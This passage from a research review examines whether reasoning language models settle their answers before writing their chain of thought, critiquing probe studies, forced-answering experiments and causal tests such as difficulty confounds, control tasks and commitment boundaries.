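In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on the first few tokens of models' reasoning about mathematics problems to predict whether the models would succeed. After four tokens, the probes' average AUC was 0.84. Half of the problems came from the easiest levels of the benchmark and half from the hardest, and one of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a predictor given only which half a problem came from would score about 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard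 half, so it detected more than which half a problem came from. But each half still mixes easier and harder problems, so the probe may still have been detecting difficulty.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, removed that mixture by using many attempts at the same problem. The AUC compares pairs of a success and a failure. Some pairs come from the same problem and others from different problems, so the overall score is a weighted average:

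$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda \, \text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda) \, \text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. The same split works for the violent-word example, with groups in place of problems: λ is 450/2,500 = 0.18, and the AUC is 0.5 within groups and 2,025/2,050 = 0.988 between groups, which again gives an overall AUC of 0.90. David's study has one attempt per problem, so λ is zero and the score reflects only how well the probe ranks problems, which a measure of difficulty alone could do.

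Bulut reconstructed David's probe on public data, using 256 attempts by a small reasoning model at each of 128 problems. After four tokens, the pooled AUC was 0.849, close to the original. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the AUC within problems was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). It was also indistinguishable from chance at all nine later positions Bulut tested, up to token 512. A predictor that ignored the attempt and used only the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem scored 0.981.

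A little information about individual attempts remained. Bulut subtracted each problem's average vector and retrained the probe, which then scored 0.556 within problems at token 32. Probes trained on a single problem detected a clear signal after four tokens for three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, successful attempts were four to six times as long as failed ones, because in the failed attempts the model had answered without reasoning.

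These results don't show that a probe for the answer itself works the same way, but researchers can apply the same test to an answer probe used partway through the reasoning. They would sample several runs per question, keep the questions where the runs end in different answers, and check whether the probe can distinguish those runs.

This test can't work for a probe at the colon, because every run on a question has the same vector there, so the AUC within a question must be 0.5. Instead, one can compare questions that share the obvious features but have different answers, such as sentences that all mention an iPhone, some set in 1945 and some in 2015.

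### Concepts that bear on the answer

A model might compute something about a question that goes beyond the question's wording but falls short of an answer. Cox and colleagues looked for this by using a lens to translate their probe directions into words. They listed the five highest-scoring alphabetical tokens at each end of the direction, "yes" and "no".

On anachronisms, "impossible" appears at the "yes" end for three of the five models. On sports, words such as "impossible", "incompatible" and "unlikely" appear at the "no" end. On social chemistry, all three Qwen models have words such as "unacceptable" or "inappropriate" at the "no" end. An impossible sentence gets a "yes" on anachronisms because it contains one, but a "no" on sports because it is not a plausible report. Although the probes for different tasks are separate, this switch suggests that the directions represent impossibility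 more than "yes" or "no".

However, many of the tokens in the word lists are fragments or have no apparent connection to the task. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, where the probe's score was perfect to three decimals, the "yes" tokens are "alic", "fold", "atatype", "abouts" and "unami".

Cox and colleagues concede that a model may have no feature dedicated to its answer. On their interpretation, the probes find general concepts such as plausibility. They consider it reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer if a human observer could infer the answer from its activation. This standard is too loose, because an observer can often infer the answer from the question too, and that doesn't make the question the model's answer.

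How much this matters depends on what the concept applies to. If the model represents the whole sentence as impossible, it has effectively answered "is this plausible?" If it represents only a mismatch between iPhones and Iwo Jima, it has a strong clue but may still have to work out whether the sentence is set during the battle or describes a tourist on the beach today. The probe's score could reflect either case.

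In multiple-choice tasks, "the answer" can also mean either the content of the chosen option or the letter in front of it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trains separate probes for the two. Cox and colleagues shuffled the letters, so their probes target the content.

### The option about to be written

When a model weighs several options in writing, its activations just before it names an option must contain what it needs to produce that name. A probe trained to predict the final answer can therefore score well whenever the next option named is also the final answer. Han and colleagues separated the two by training two probes of the same type on the same activations, one to predict the next option named and one to predict the final answer.

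Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles with about five candidate answers each. Every candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. They analysed only correct runs. In runs where the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, they placed the probes at the token just before it first named a wrong one.

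The table shows each probe's accuracy, with the guessing rate in brackets. The guessing rate is higher for the next option because that option is always wrong, which leaves one fewer candidate.

| Model and task | Runs | Next option mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
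| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The probe for the next option was nearly always right in the first row, while the probe for the final answer did not clearly beat guessing in any row. The evidence from logical deduction is weaker. Only 61 runs met the original condition, so Han and colleagues also included positions after the model had named the right answer.

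They also probed for the final answer throughout the conclusion of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning on DecisionDepth. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer there, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, which is the guessing rate. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who placed a probe one token before the answer could easily mistake the high accuracy for evidence of a decision.

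The same gap appeared in layers before the last one, where we would expect a probe to favour the next option because that layer has to predict the next token. Neither target was readable at layer 16 of 32. From layer 20 onward, probes could read the next option more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy on the final answer stayed near the guessing rate.

A probe that finds no final answer may be too weak to detect one. To test this, Han and colleagues planted an answer in the activations by adding the vector for the correct candidate at various strengths, then retrained the probe. On DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, the probe recovered the planted answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth, and 24.9% at three hundredths. Without planting, it was right 22.1% of the time, so any natural signal of this form was weaker than the weakest one planted. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's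 accuracy without planting fell between its accuracies at the two lower strengths.

On logical deduction, the probe could not detect a planted answer at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find a natural one is little evidence that none exists. The test also covers only one form of signal, and the probe might miss an answer that the model represents in a direction unrelated to the candidate's own vector.

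Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. This model reasoned at length before answering, and the probe could use all of the reasoning so far. They tested it at points where the next option letter appeared within 64 tokens and differed from the final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat it by 23.0 points. Layer 31 gave similar results.

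Some of this difference arises because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next option keeps changing, which makes the next option harder to predict. Even the best fixed letter for each question would match the next option only 57.7% of the time. So the two scores don't measure how much information the activations hold about each target.

The high score for the final answer held up in several other checks. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter gained only 17.5 points, so the probe was not just copying recent text. At positions before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the probe still beat the baseline by 40.2 points. Some of this early signal could come from the text, though, because the reasoning may have discussed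 an option's content without giving its letter.

It is unclear why the two settings differ, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed at once. Qwen3.5-4B, which showed the first pattern on the puzzles, showed the second on MMLU in an exploratory run, so a difference between models is probably not the whole explanation. Han and colleagues tried to run both models on both tasks under the same conditions, but their probes for the next option did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. They make no claim about that comparison, because a probe's failure to train does not show whether the information is there.

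Their attempt to find out whether these signals affect the output also failed. They steered Qwen3.5-4B's activations on DecisionDepth in the direction that made the probe favour another candidate. To check the method, they steered at the point where the model states its answer, where steering should have an effect if it has one anywhere. None of the 400 answers changed. Because the method failed this check, its results can't show whether the model uses either signal or whether naming an option contributes to the decision. They also don't count against the successful steering by Cox and colleagues.

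In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues also replaced the entire layer-20 vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. This is unsurprising, since the vector came from just before that candidate's name. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, against 0.3% without any replacement. This suggests that changing which candidate the model mentions next need not change its decision, but Han and colleagues had not set in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

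Cox and colleagues probe the model at a colon, where the next word usually won't be one of the options, but a milder form of the problem could still arise. The worked examples in each prompt give the model a template for its reasoning. If reasoning that leads to "yes" tends to start with a different sentence from reasoning that leads to "no", a probe might detect the upcoming opening sentence instead of the conclusion.

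### Patterns the probe has learned

A probe is a trained model, so a powerful one can learn to produce the right labels from activations that contain little information about them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels.

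A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. MLP probes are small neural networks.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes look the same on the real task, but the control task shows that the large network could have got most of its accuracy from memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

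*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because giving each word a random label creates a trivial task, unlike real language, that a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Its own method, which gets the labels by prompting a model, scored 74.48% on the control task and so looked like the least selective method compared, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who already has the activations. This measure accounts for how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy.

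When a probe is used to detect early answers, the main protection against memorisation is to test it on new questions. Han and colleagues found such memorisation when they trained four probes of increasing size to predict the final answer to DecisionDepth puzzles from activations before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% for the smallest probe to 95.9% for the largest, which had 6.3 million parameters, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, about the rate for guessing.

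A probe tested on new questions can still rely on patterns they share with the training questions, such as a vector's position in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which vectors from a chain of thought help the model answer correctly when copied into another run. Vectors from early positions help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the study shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

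Shuffling labels can also show that a baseline is too low. On lettered multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues' probe predicted which option DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would mention next with 79.4% accuracy, when guessing should have given about 33%. But a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 42.6%, because the model tends to go through the options in order. Han and colleagues did not count this result as support for their main finding.

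These checks matter most for powerful probes. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance on their long chains of thought. The probes that worked combined activations from many tokens and learned how much weight to give each one. Jo used an existing tool that answers questions about activations in ordinary language and needs no training for the task, but its readings depended on how Jo worded the question.

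### What a decoding claim needs, and what survives

Someone who wants to show that activations contain an early answer should report:

- the score of a classifier trained on the text alone, including any reasoning the model has written by that point
- the probe's score among questions that share the obvious features or, for probes partway through the reasoning, among several runs on the same question
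- the score of a second probe, at the same position, for the option the model will mention next
- the scores on new questions and with shuffled labels
- the probe's predictions on questions where the model is wrong, which separate the model's answer from the correct one
- a test with a planted signal, if the probe finds nothing.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends also comparing the probe with the model's own preference between the answers at the same point. In that study, a model's directly elicited answer usually became reliably correct only near the end of its reasoning, but probes could read intermediate results, such as the carried digits in a sum, much earlier.

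No result here passes every check. The final-answer signal in Qwen3-8B on MMLU comes closest, since it held up in the comparison with the next option, with shuffled labels and when the model made mistakes. Han and colleagues used the most common letter as a baseline rather than a text classifier, but a question's wording is a poor guide to whether the right option is B or C. A classifier given the reasoning so far would be a tougher test. Boppana and colleagues ran a similar comparison using another language model. On easy questions, it identified the final answer later than their probes did, but it was allowed to reply that it couldn't tell yet.

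The near-perfect scores of Cox and colleagues also hold up in several respects. Their probes are too simple to memorise much, worked on new questions, and predicted the answers of a model that was often wrong. But the study lacks a text-only baseline. A few words in the question can reveal the answer on anachronisms and social chemistry, while on logical deduction the answer depends on how the clues fit together. Cues in the question could therefore explain the differences between tasks just as well as the need for written reasoning does.

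The tool-use scores of Esakkiraja and colleagues are harder to interpret for the same reason. This problem affects the findings of Zahedi and colleagues less. Before any reasoning, their lenses ranked the answer word first, including words such as "Canberra" that don't appear in the question, so a cue that merely correlates with "yes" or "no" can't explain the findings.

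## Early guesses that reasoning later revises

A model may favour one answer early in its reasoning and give another at the end. So even if a probe passes the checks in the previous section and does decode an answer from the model's activations, the model may not have committed to that answer, contrary to step 3 of the argument. Even an answer that never changes may have stayed the same only because the reasoning never supported a different one.

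### Leanings, guesses and commitments

Researchers usually find out which answer a model favours partway through its reasoning by forced answering, which means cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. The table gives an invented example for a question with four options. Each row shows how likely the model is to give each answer if its reasoning is cut short at that point.

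| Sentences before the cut | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Before any reasoning, the model leans towards A, meaning that A is the most likely answer but has a probability below one half. After ten sentences, the model's guess is B, meaning that B's probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Later reasoning replaces B with C. The model keeps C, even though C is slightly less likely at 20 sentences than B was at ten. Neither row alone is enough to tell which guess the model would keep.

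Saying that a model has committed to an answer, in the sense of step 3, is a claim about what it would do next, so high confidence at one moment can't establish it. Persistence and survival are two further kinds of evidence. Persistence means that the forced answer stays the same from that moment to the end of the model's own reasoning. Survival means that the model keeps its answer after a researcher inserts reasoning that points to a different one. Survival is the stronger evidence, but it depends on how persuasive the inserted reasoning is, so a claim of commitment needs to state the range of inserted reasoning it covers.

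Cox and colleagues tested whether models' early answers survived edits to their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies and had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The original model then answered from the edited reasoning. The five models changed their answers in 52 to 78% of cases on anachronisms, but in only 10 to 38% on social chemistry. The probes had scored at least 0.988 on both tasks, so a high score did not show whether a model was committed to its early answer against this kind of edited argument.

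### A bound from accuracy

Accuracy figures alone can show that reasoning changes some answers. Let b be the share of questions that a model gets wrong when it answers immediately but right when it reasons first, and let c be the share for which the reverse is true. Reasoning then raises accuracy by d = b − c, and the share of questions on which the two answers differ is at least

$$b + c = d + 2c \ge d$$

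If reasoning raises accuracy by d percentage points, at least d% of the answers must differ from those given without reasoning. The true figure is higher whenever reasoning also changes some correct answers to wrong ones.

On 500 sports questions, Gemma 2 9B scored 77.8% when it answered immediately and 89.0% when it reasoned first. For an 11.2-point gain, at least 56 answers must have differed between the two conditions. If reasoning also made 20 correct answers wrong, it must have corrected 76 others, so 96 answers would have differed.

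The probe's AUC of 0.956 on the same task is consistent with this, because a probe with that AUC can still misclassify many questions. If the scores for "yes" and "no" questions follow two bell curves of equal width, and the two answers are equally common, the best possible cut-off classifies about 89% of questions correctly. The other 11% is about as many as the bound requires. A probe that detected only the model's immediate answer and how strongly the model favoured it could therefore have predicted the final answer about this well.

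However, Cox and colleagues used different prompts for the two conditions, so some of the 56 answers may differ for that reason.

Another of their experiments kept the original prompt but replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis. Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of the sports answers it had got right, so the prompt is probably not the whole explanation. This was by far the highest rate in the study. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the rate was 20% or less.

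On anachronisms, reasoning seemed to add 11.8 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 6% of correct answers changed. If reasoning alone had produced that gain, at least 13.6% of them should have changed. With only 50 replies, the shortfall could be due to chance, but it suggests that the different prompt accounts for part of the gain.

### Confidence during a long chain of thought

Boppana and colleagues make the best case that large reasoning models settle easy questions early. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU exam questions with errors marked, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All of them have four options. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

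- An attention probe pools the activations of all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning and makes the model choose a letter.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and names the answer it is heading towards. Its instructions are not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" when in doubt.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. Averaged over all positions, R1's probe predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time. The same type of probe trained on random labels was right 28.2% of the time, about the rate for guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

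The researchers quantified this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises as the reasoning proceeds. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over a chain of thought while the monitor's rises from 10% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.9, a gap of 0.7. If both rise from 30% to 100%, the gap is zero, and the answer becomes readable in the text as fast as it does inside the model. For the actual measure, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the accuracies and averaged the difference in slope over the whole chain.

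| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap differs sharply between the benchmarks for R1, but less so for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions is still about half as large as on the easy ones. Part of every gap comes from the monitor's instructions, because a monitor instructed to be cautious starts low and has more room to rise.

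A large model may recall the answer to an exam question that a small model has to work out. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models trained to imitate R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses (41%), the probe's confidence in one answer was at least 90% when the reasoning began and never fell below that. One of these questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was above 90% at the end of the prompt and didn't change while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

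When the researchers stopped R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. So on many easy questions, the probe can decode the final answer early, and R1's later reasoning doesn't change it.

All of this is evidence that R1's answers persisted, but the researchers did not insert contrary reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether R1 would have kept these answers against it. The 215 responses were also selected because they stayed above 90%. One would need to know how many responses started that high and then fell before treating an early reading of 90% as a commitment.

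In another example, the probe's confidence fell from such a level. The question was what Python 3 outputs for "print tuple[0]", where the first item of the tuple is "abcd". Python 2 prints "abcd", but Python 3 requires brackets after "print", so the line causes an error. The probe initially favoured option B, which follows the Python 2 rule, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Just before that step, the probe would have shown high confidence in an answer that R1 was about to abandon.

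### Does "wait" mean anything?

If models often wrote "wait" or "actually" while their internal confidence stayed high, those words would not reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had their monitor mark every step (roughly a paragraph) in which the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. The table gives the number of marked steps per 1,000 on MMLU. A response is "steady" if the probe stayed at or above 90% throughout.

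| Type of step | R1, steady | R1, other | GPT-OSS, steady | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realisation | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All three | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

Second thoughts are about twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident. The researchers conclude that second thoughts mostly reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. The table supports a weaker claim, because responses with steady confidence still contain a second thought about every 50 steps for R1 and every 19 for GPT-OSS.

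It is also unclear how closely changes in the text follow changes in the probe. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as it did otherwise. No such pattern appeared on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied substantially with the length of the window and the size of the change. The Python example, where the text and the probe changed together, may not be typical.

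### Guesses that models drop

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. They used GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of competition mathematics, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Their threshold for a guess adapts to each run. If p₀ is the model's confidence in its answer with no reasoning and pₙ its confidence after all n sentences, the threshold is halfway between them:

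$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

For example, with p₀ = 0.3 and pₙ = 0.9, an answer counts as a guess once its probability exceeds 0.6. A guess that differs from the final answer is an intermediate guess.

On MATH-500, the easier of the two mathematics sets, GPT-OSS 20B made many intermediate guesses, to which it assigned an average likelihood of 0.69 before dropping them. The counts imply that 41% of runs on MATH-500 and 65% of runs on GPQA-Diamond contained at least one such guess. Runs with intermediate guesses were more than twice as long on average as runs without them (688 tokens against 306 on MATH-500). Different runs on the same problem also tended to go through the same wrong guesses, so these are unlikely to have been random slips.

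Confidence in the final answer usually rose suddenly. Scalena and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the sentence that produces the largest rise. For GPT-OSS 20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the reasoning for GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the benchmark, but after only 13 to 23% for Gemma 4. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the halfway threshold in every run they analysed.

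This establishes persistence after the boundary. To test survival, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME 2025, the harder mathematics set, by adding or subtracting up to 5. One condition kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it, while the other kept the full text and altered only numbers after the boundary. They then forced the model to answer, and the table shows how often its answer matched the original.

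| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer depends much more on the text before the boundary, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the alterations come after the boundary, the model can still use the intact derivation before it, but it has no intact text to use when they come earlier.

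The last column also shows that the commitment is limited. Altering a fifth of the later numbers left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs, but altering half of them changed it in 28%. Some of those changes may be copying, since the altered numbers can include the answer itself where the model had already written it down. Either way, the later text can change the answer, though it seldom does when unaltered. That text often consists of checks, and a check that passes would also leave the answer unchanged.

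Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it. This is some evidence against the view that second thoughts reflect real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues compared whole responses rather than positions within a response.

Scalena and colleagues excluded runs on questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning, and runs in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. In these cases, the answer is most likely to be settled from the start, so the study can't show how common such answers are. The exclusion may also partly explain why the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on task difficulty.

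The other feature is that the model is forced to answer. The researchers acknowledge that the phrase they use to elicit an answer may push the model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. A guess with a likelihood of 0.69 is the answer the model would give if stopped at that point, but the model may have had no tendency to stop there.

### How often a forced answer changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the same technique but included the easy questions. On average across their four tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the reasoning on only 32% of questions, but the tasks differed widely. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the forced answer never changed, from before the first sentence of reasoning to the end. The figures in brackets exclude changes that lasted only a few sentences.

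| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS 20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6 (67.0) | 67.9 (73.1) | 56.1 (63.6) |
| Numerical answers | 19.4 (23.5) | 31.2 (37.5) | 9.9 (14.6) |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 (63.0) | 60.1 (80.2) | 74.7 (97.3) |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 (98.8) | 99.0 (100) | 87.3 (96.1) |

The paper's title is close to the truth for tool choice, because the models almost always kept the choice they would have made without reasoning. It is wrong for most mathematics questions with numerical answers. Qwen3-4B kept its immediate answer after reasoning about one time in five, and GPT-OSS 20B about one time in ten. The 32% average is this low partly because the study used only 500 numerical questions, compared with 1,000 for each of the other tasks.

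On the numerical questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed 7.15 times per run on average, but only 1.64 times after Datta and colleagues filtered out short-lived changes. They regard these short-lived changes as noise in the model's intermediate state. A brief change could also be a hypothesis that the model considers for two sentences and then rejects, and forced answering can't distinguish such a hypothesis from noise.

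Their other main finding is that Qwen3-4B writes another 760 tokens on average after its answer last changes. On three much harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, answers changed more often, but 32 to 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change. This is weaker evidence of an early decision than it seems, because if an answer changes once, at a random point, half of the reasoning will follow that point on average. The last change can also be identified only in retrospect, whether by the model or an observer, because the answer could change again while the model is still writing.

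*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applies a stricter standard and finds much later commitments. It covers 77 addition problems with four- or six-digit numbers and three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training. Each version wrote its own chain of thought for every problem, and all three versions then had to answer at the natural breaks in each chain. An answer counts as committed from the first break where it is correct and stays correct at every later break.

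Halfway through the reasoning, 0 to 18.8% of runs were committed, depending on the version and the length of the numbers. The range was 0 to 44.4% at 80% of the way through and 40.0 to 84.4% by the end.

Yet in chains that ended in the correct sum, the models' forced answers were often right before any reasoning, much less accurate after the first few steps, and accurate again near the end. The tool-call probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues also did worse partway through the reasoning.

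The dip doesn't show that the model lost the answer and found it again, because someone who interrupts a model while it is adding the hundreds column may just get the hundreds digit. Forced answering can therefore hide an answer the model still has, as well as produce one it would not have settled on. The measure also counts only correct answers, so a model that kept the same wrong sum throughout would be recorded as never having committed. The late commitments in this study partly result from these choices, and they come from a task in which nearly every intermediate step is itself a number.

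Models that reason without words may also favour an answer before settling on it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied models that take a fixed number of reasoning steps as vectors instead of text. The models' outputs began to favour an answer before their internal states had settled on one. On commonsense questions, the first few steps were enough for most of the answers the models ever got right, while on arithmetic later steps often added more correct answers.

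### Walking to the car wash

Jo ran a small experiment on a wrong answer that reasoning ought to revise. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the user wants to wash a car and that the car wash is 100 metres away, then asked whether the user should walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, recommended driving in ten, and made no clear recommendation in six. Letting it reason at length barely helped, although nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with long reasoning.

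Jo then used the question-answering tool from the previous section to ask whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". Just before the model gave its recommendation, the tool answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. Jo tentatively interprets this to mean that the model defaults to "walk" and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default late.

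If that is right, the early reading reflected a leaning that the reasoning could still overturn. But the five readings came just before the model wrote the opposite answer, when most of the reasoning was over. Either the change came at the last moment or the tool was picking up something other than the answer. The second is a serious possibility, because even when the tool was applied as the model wrote the word "drive", it gave the right answer in only three of the six runs. Jo describes the results as preliminary, and they cover one model, one question and one layer.

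The behaviour is easier to interpret than the readings. In most runs, the model reasoned at length but kept a wrong answer that a single fact in the question rules out. In one run that Jo examined closely, the model briefly raised the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash, but recommended walking without settling the point.

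## Two routes to the same answer

Step 4 of the argument, that an answer worked out before any reasoning is written produces the final answer and the text does not, doesn't follow even if the model has such an early answer. The text may lead to the same answer, and an early answer that goes unused looks the same from outside as one that produces the final answer by itself.

### The paths from question to answer

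The possible causes form a small graph. The question leads to the early answer, which the model computes in its layers, and it also leads to the text. From there, several arrows may or may not exist:

- from the early answer straight to the final one, because attention can fetch information from earlier positions
- from the early answer to the text, because a model that leans towards "yes" may write reasons for "yes"
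- from the text to the final answer, because the model reads its own text when it answers
- from the question straight to the final answer, because the question is still in view and the model can work the answer out again.

Step 4 requires the early answer to determine the final answer directly, with the text having no effect on the final answer. An early answer that acts only through the text doesn't meet this condition. If the early answer and the text would each be enough to produce the final answer without the other, the two routes are redundant.

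### Two rocks and one bottle

The obvious way to test whether something causes an answer is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. This is an experimental version of the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies some well-known problem cases for this theory to neural networks.

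In one case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and both rocks hit it. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so the removal test implies that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which is redundancy with both routes active.

Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. This is called preemption, where one cause acts first and cuts off the other. Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but the bottle would still have broken without it, so the test misses the real cause. The same happens in a diagram from *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which describes a programming language for causal diagrams. A neuron labelled Gen makes another, Pvt, fire, but Pvt still fires when Gen is switched off because a third neuron, Maj, acts as a backup.

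Mueller writes that removing a preempting component from a network would reveal it. This wouldn't work in the rock example, because the backup makes up for the whole loss, so the claim can hold only where the backup makes up for just part of it.

Applied to a chain of thought, the removal test gives the same result in three different situations:

| Situation | What produces the answer | Answer without the early answer | Answer without the text |
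|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes act | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The early answer cuts off the text | The early answer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The text cuts off the early answer | The text | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A model whose written reasoning has no effect on its answer would also keep that answer when a researcher removes the text, so researchers need to intervene on both routes to distinguish it from these three.

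In practice, causes inside a network often add up, as Mueller points out, and each then leaves a measurable trace. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever a score s is positive, with probability

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

and suppose the early answer adds 2 to the score and the text adds 3.

| Change | Score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.993 |
| Text removed | 2 | 0.881 |
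| Early answer removed | 3 | 0.953 |
| Text reversed | −1 | 0.269 |

Removing either route changes the probability of "yes" but leaves it the most likely answer, so a researcher who records only the answer would wrongly conclude that neither route matters. Reversing the text changes the answer, even though removing it does not.

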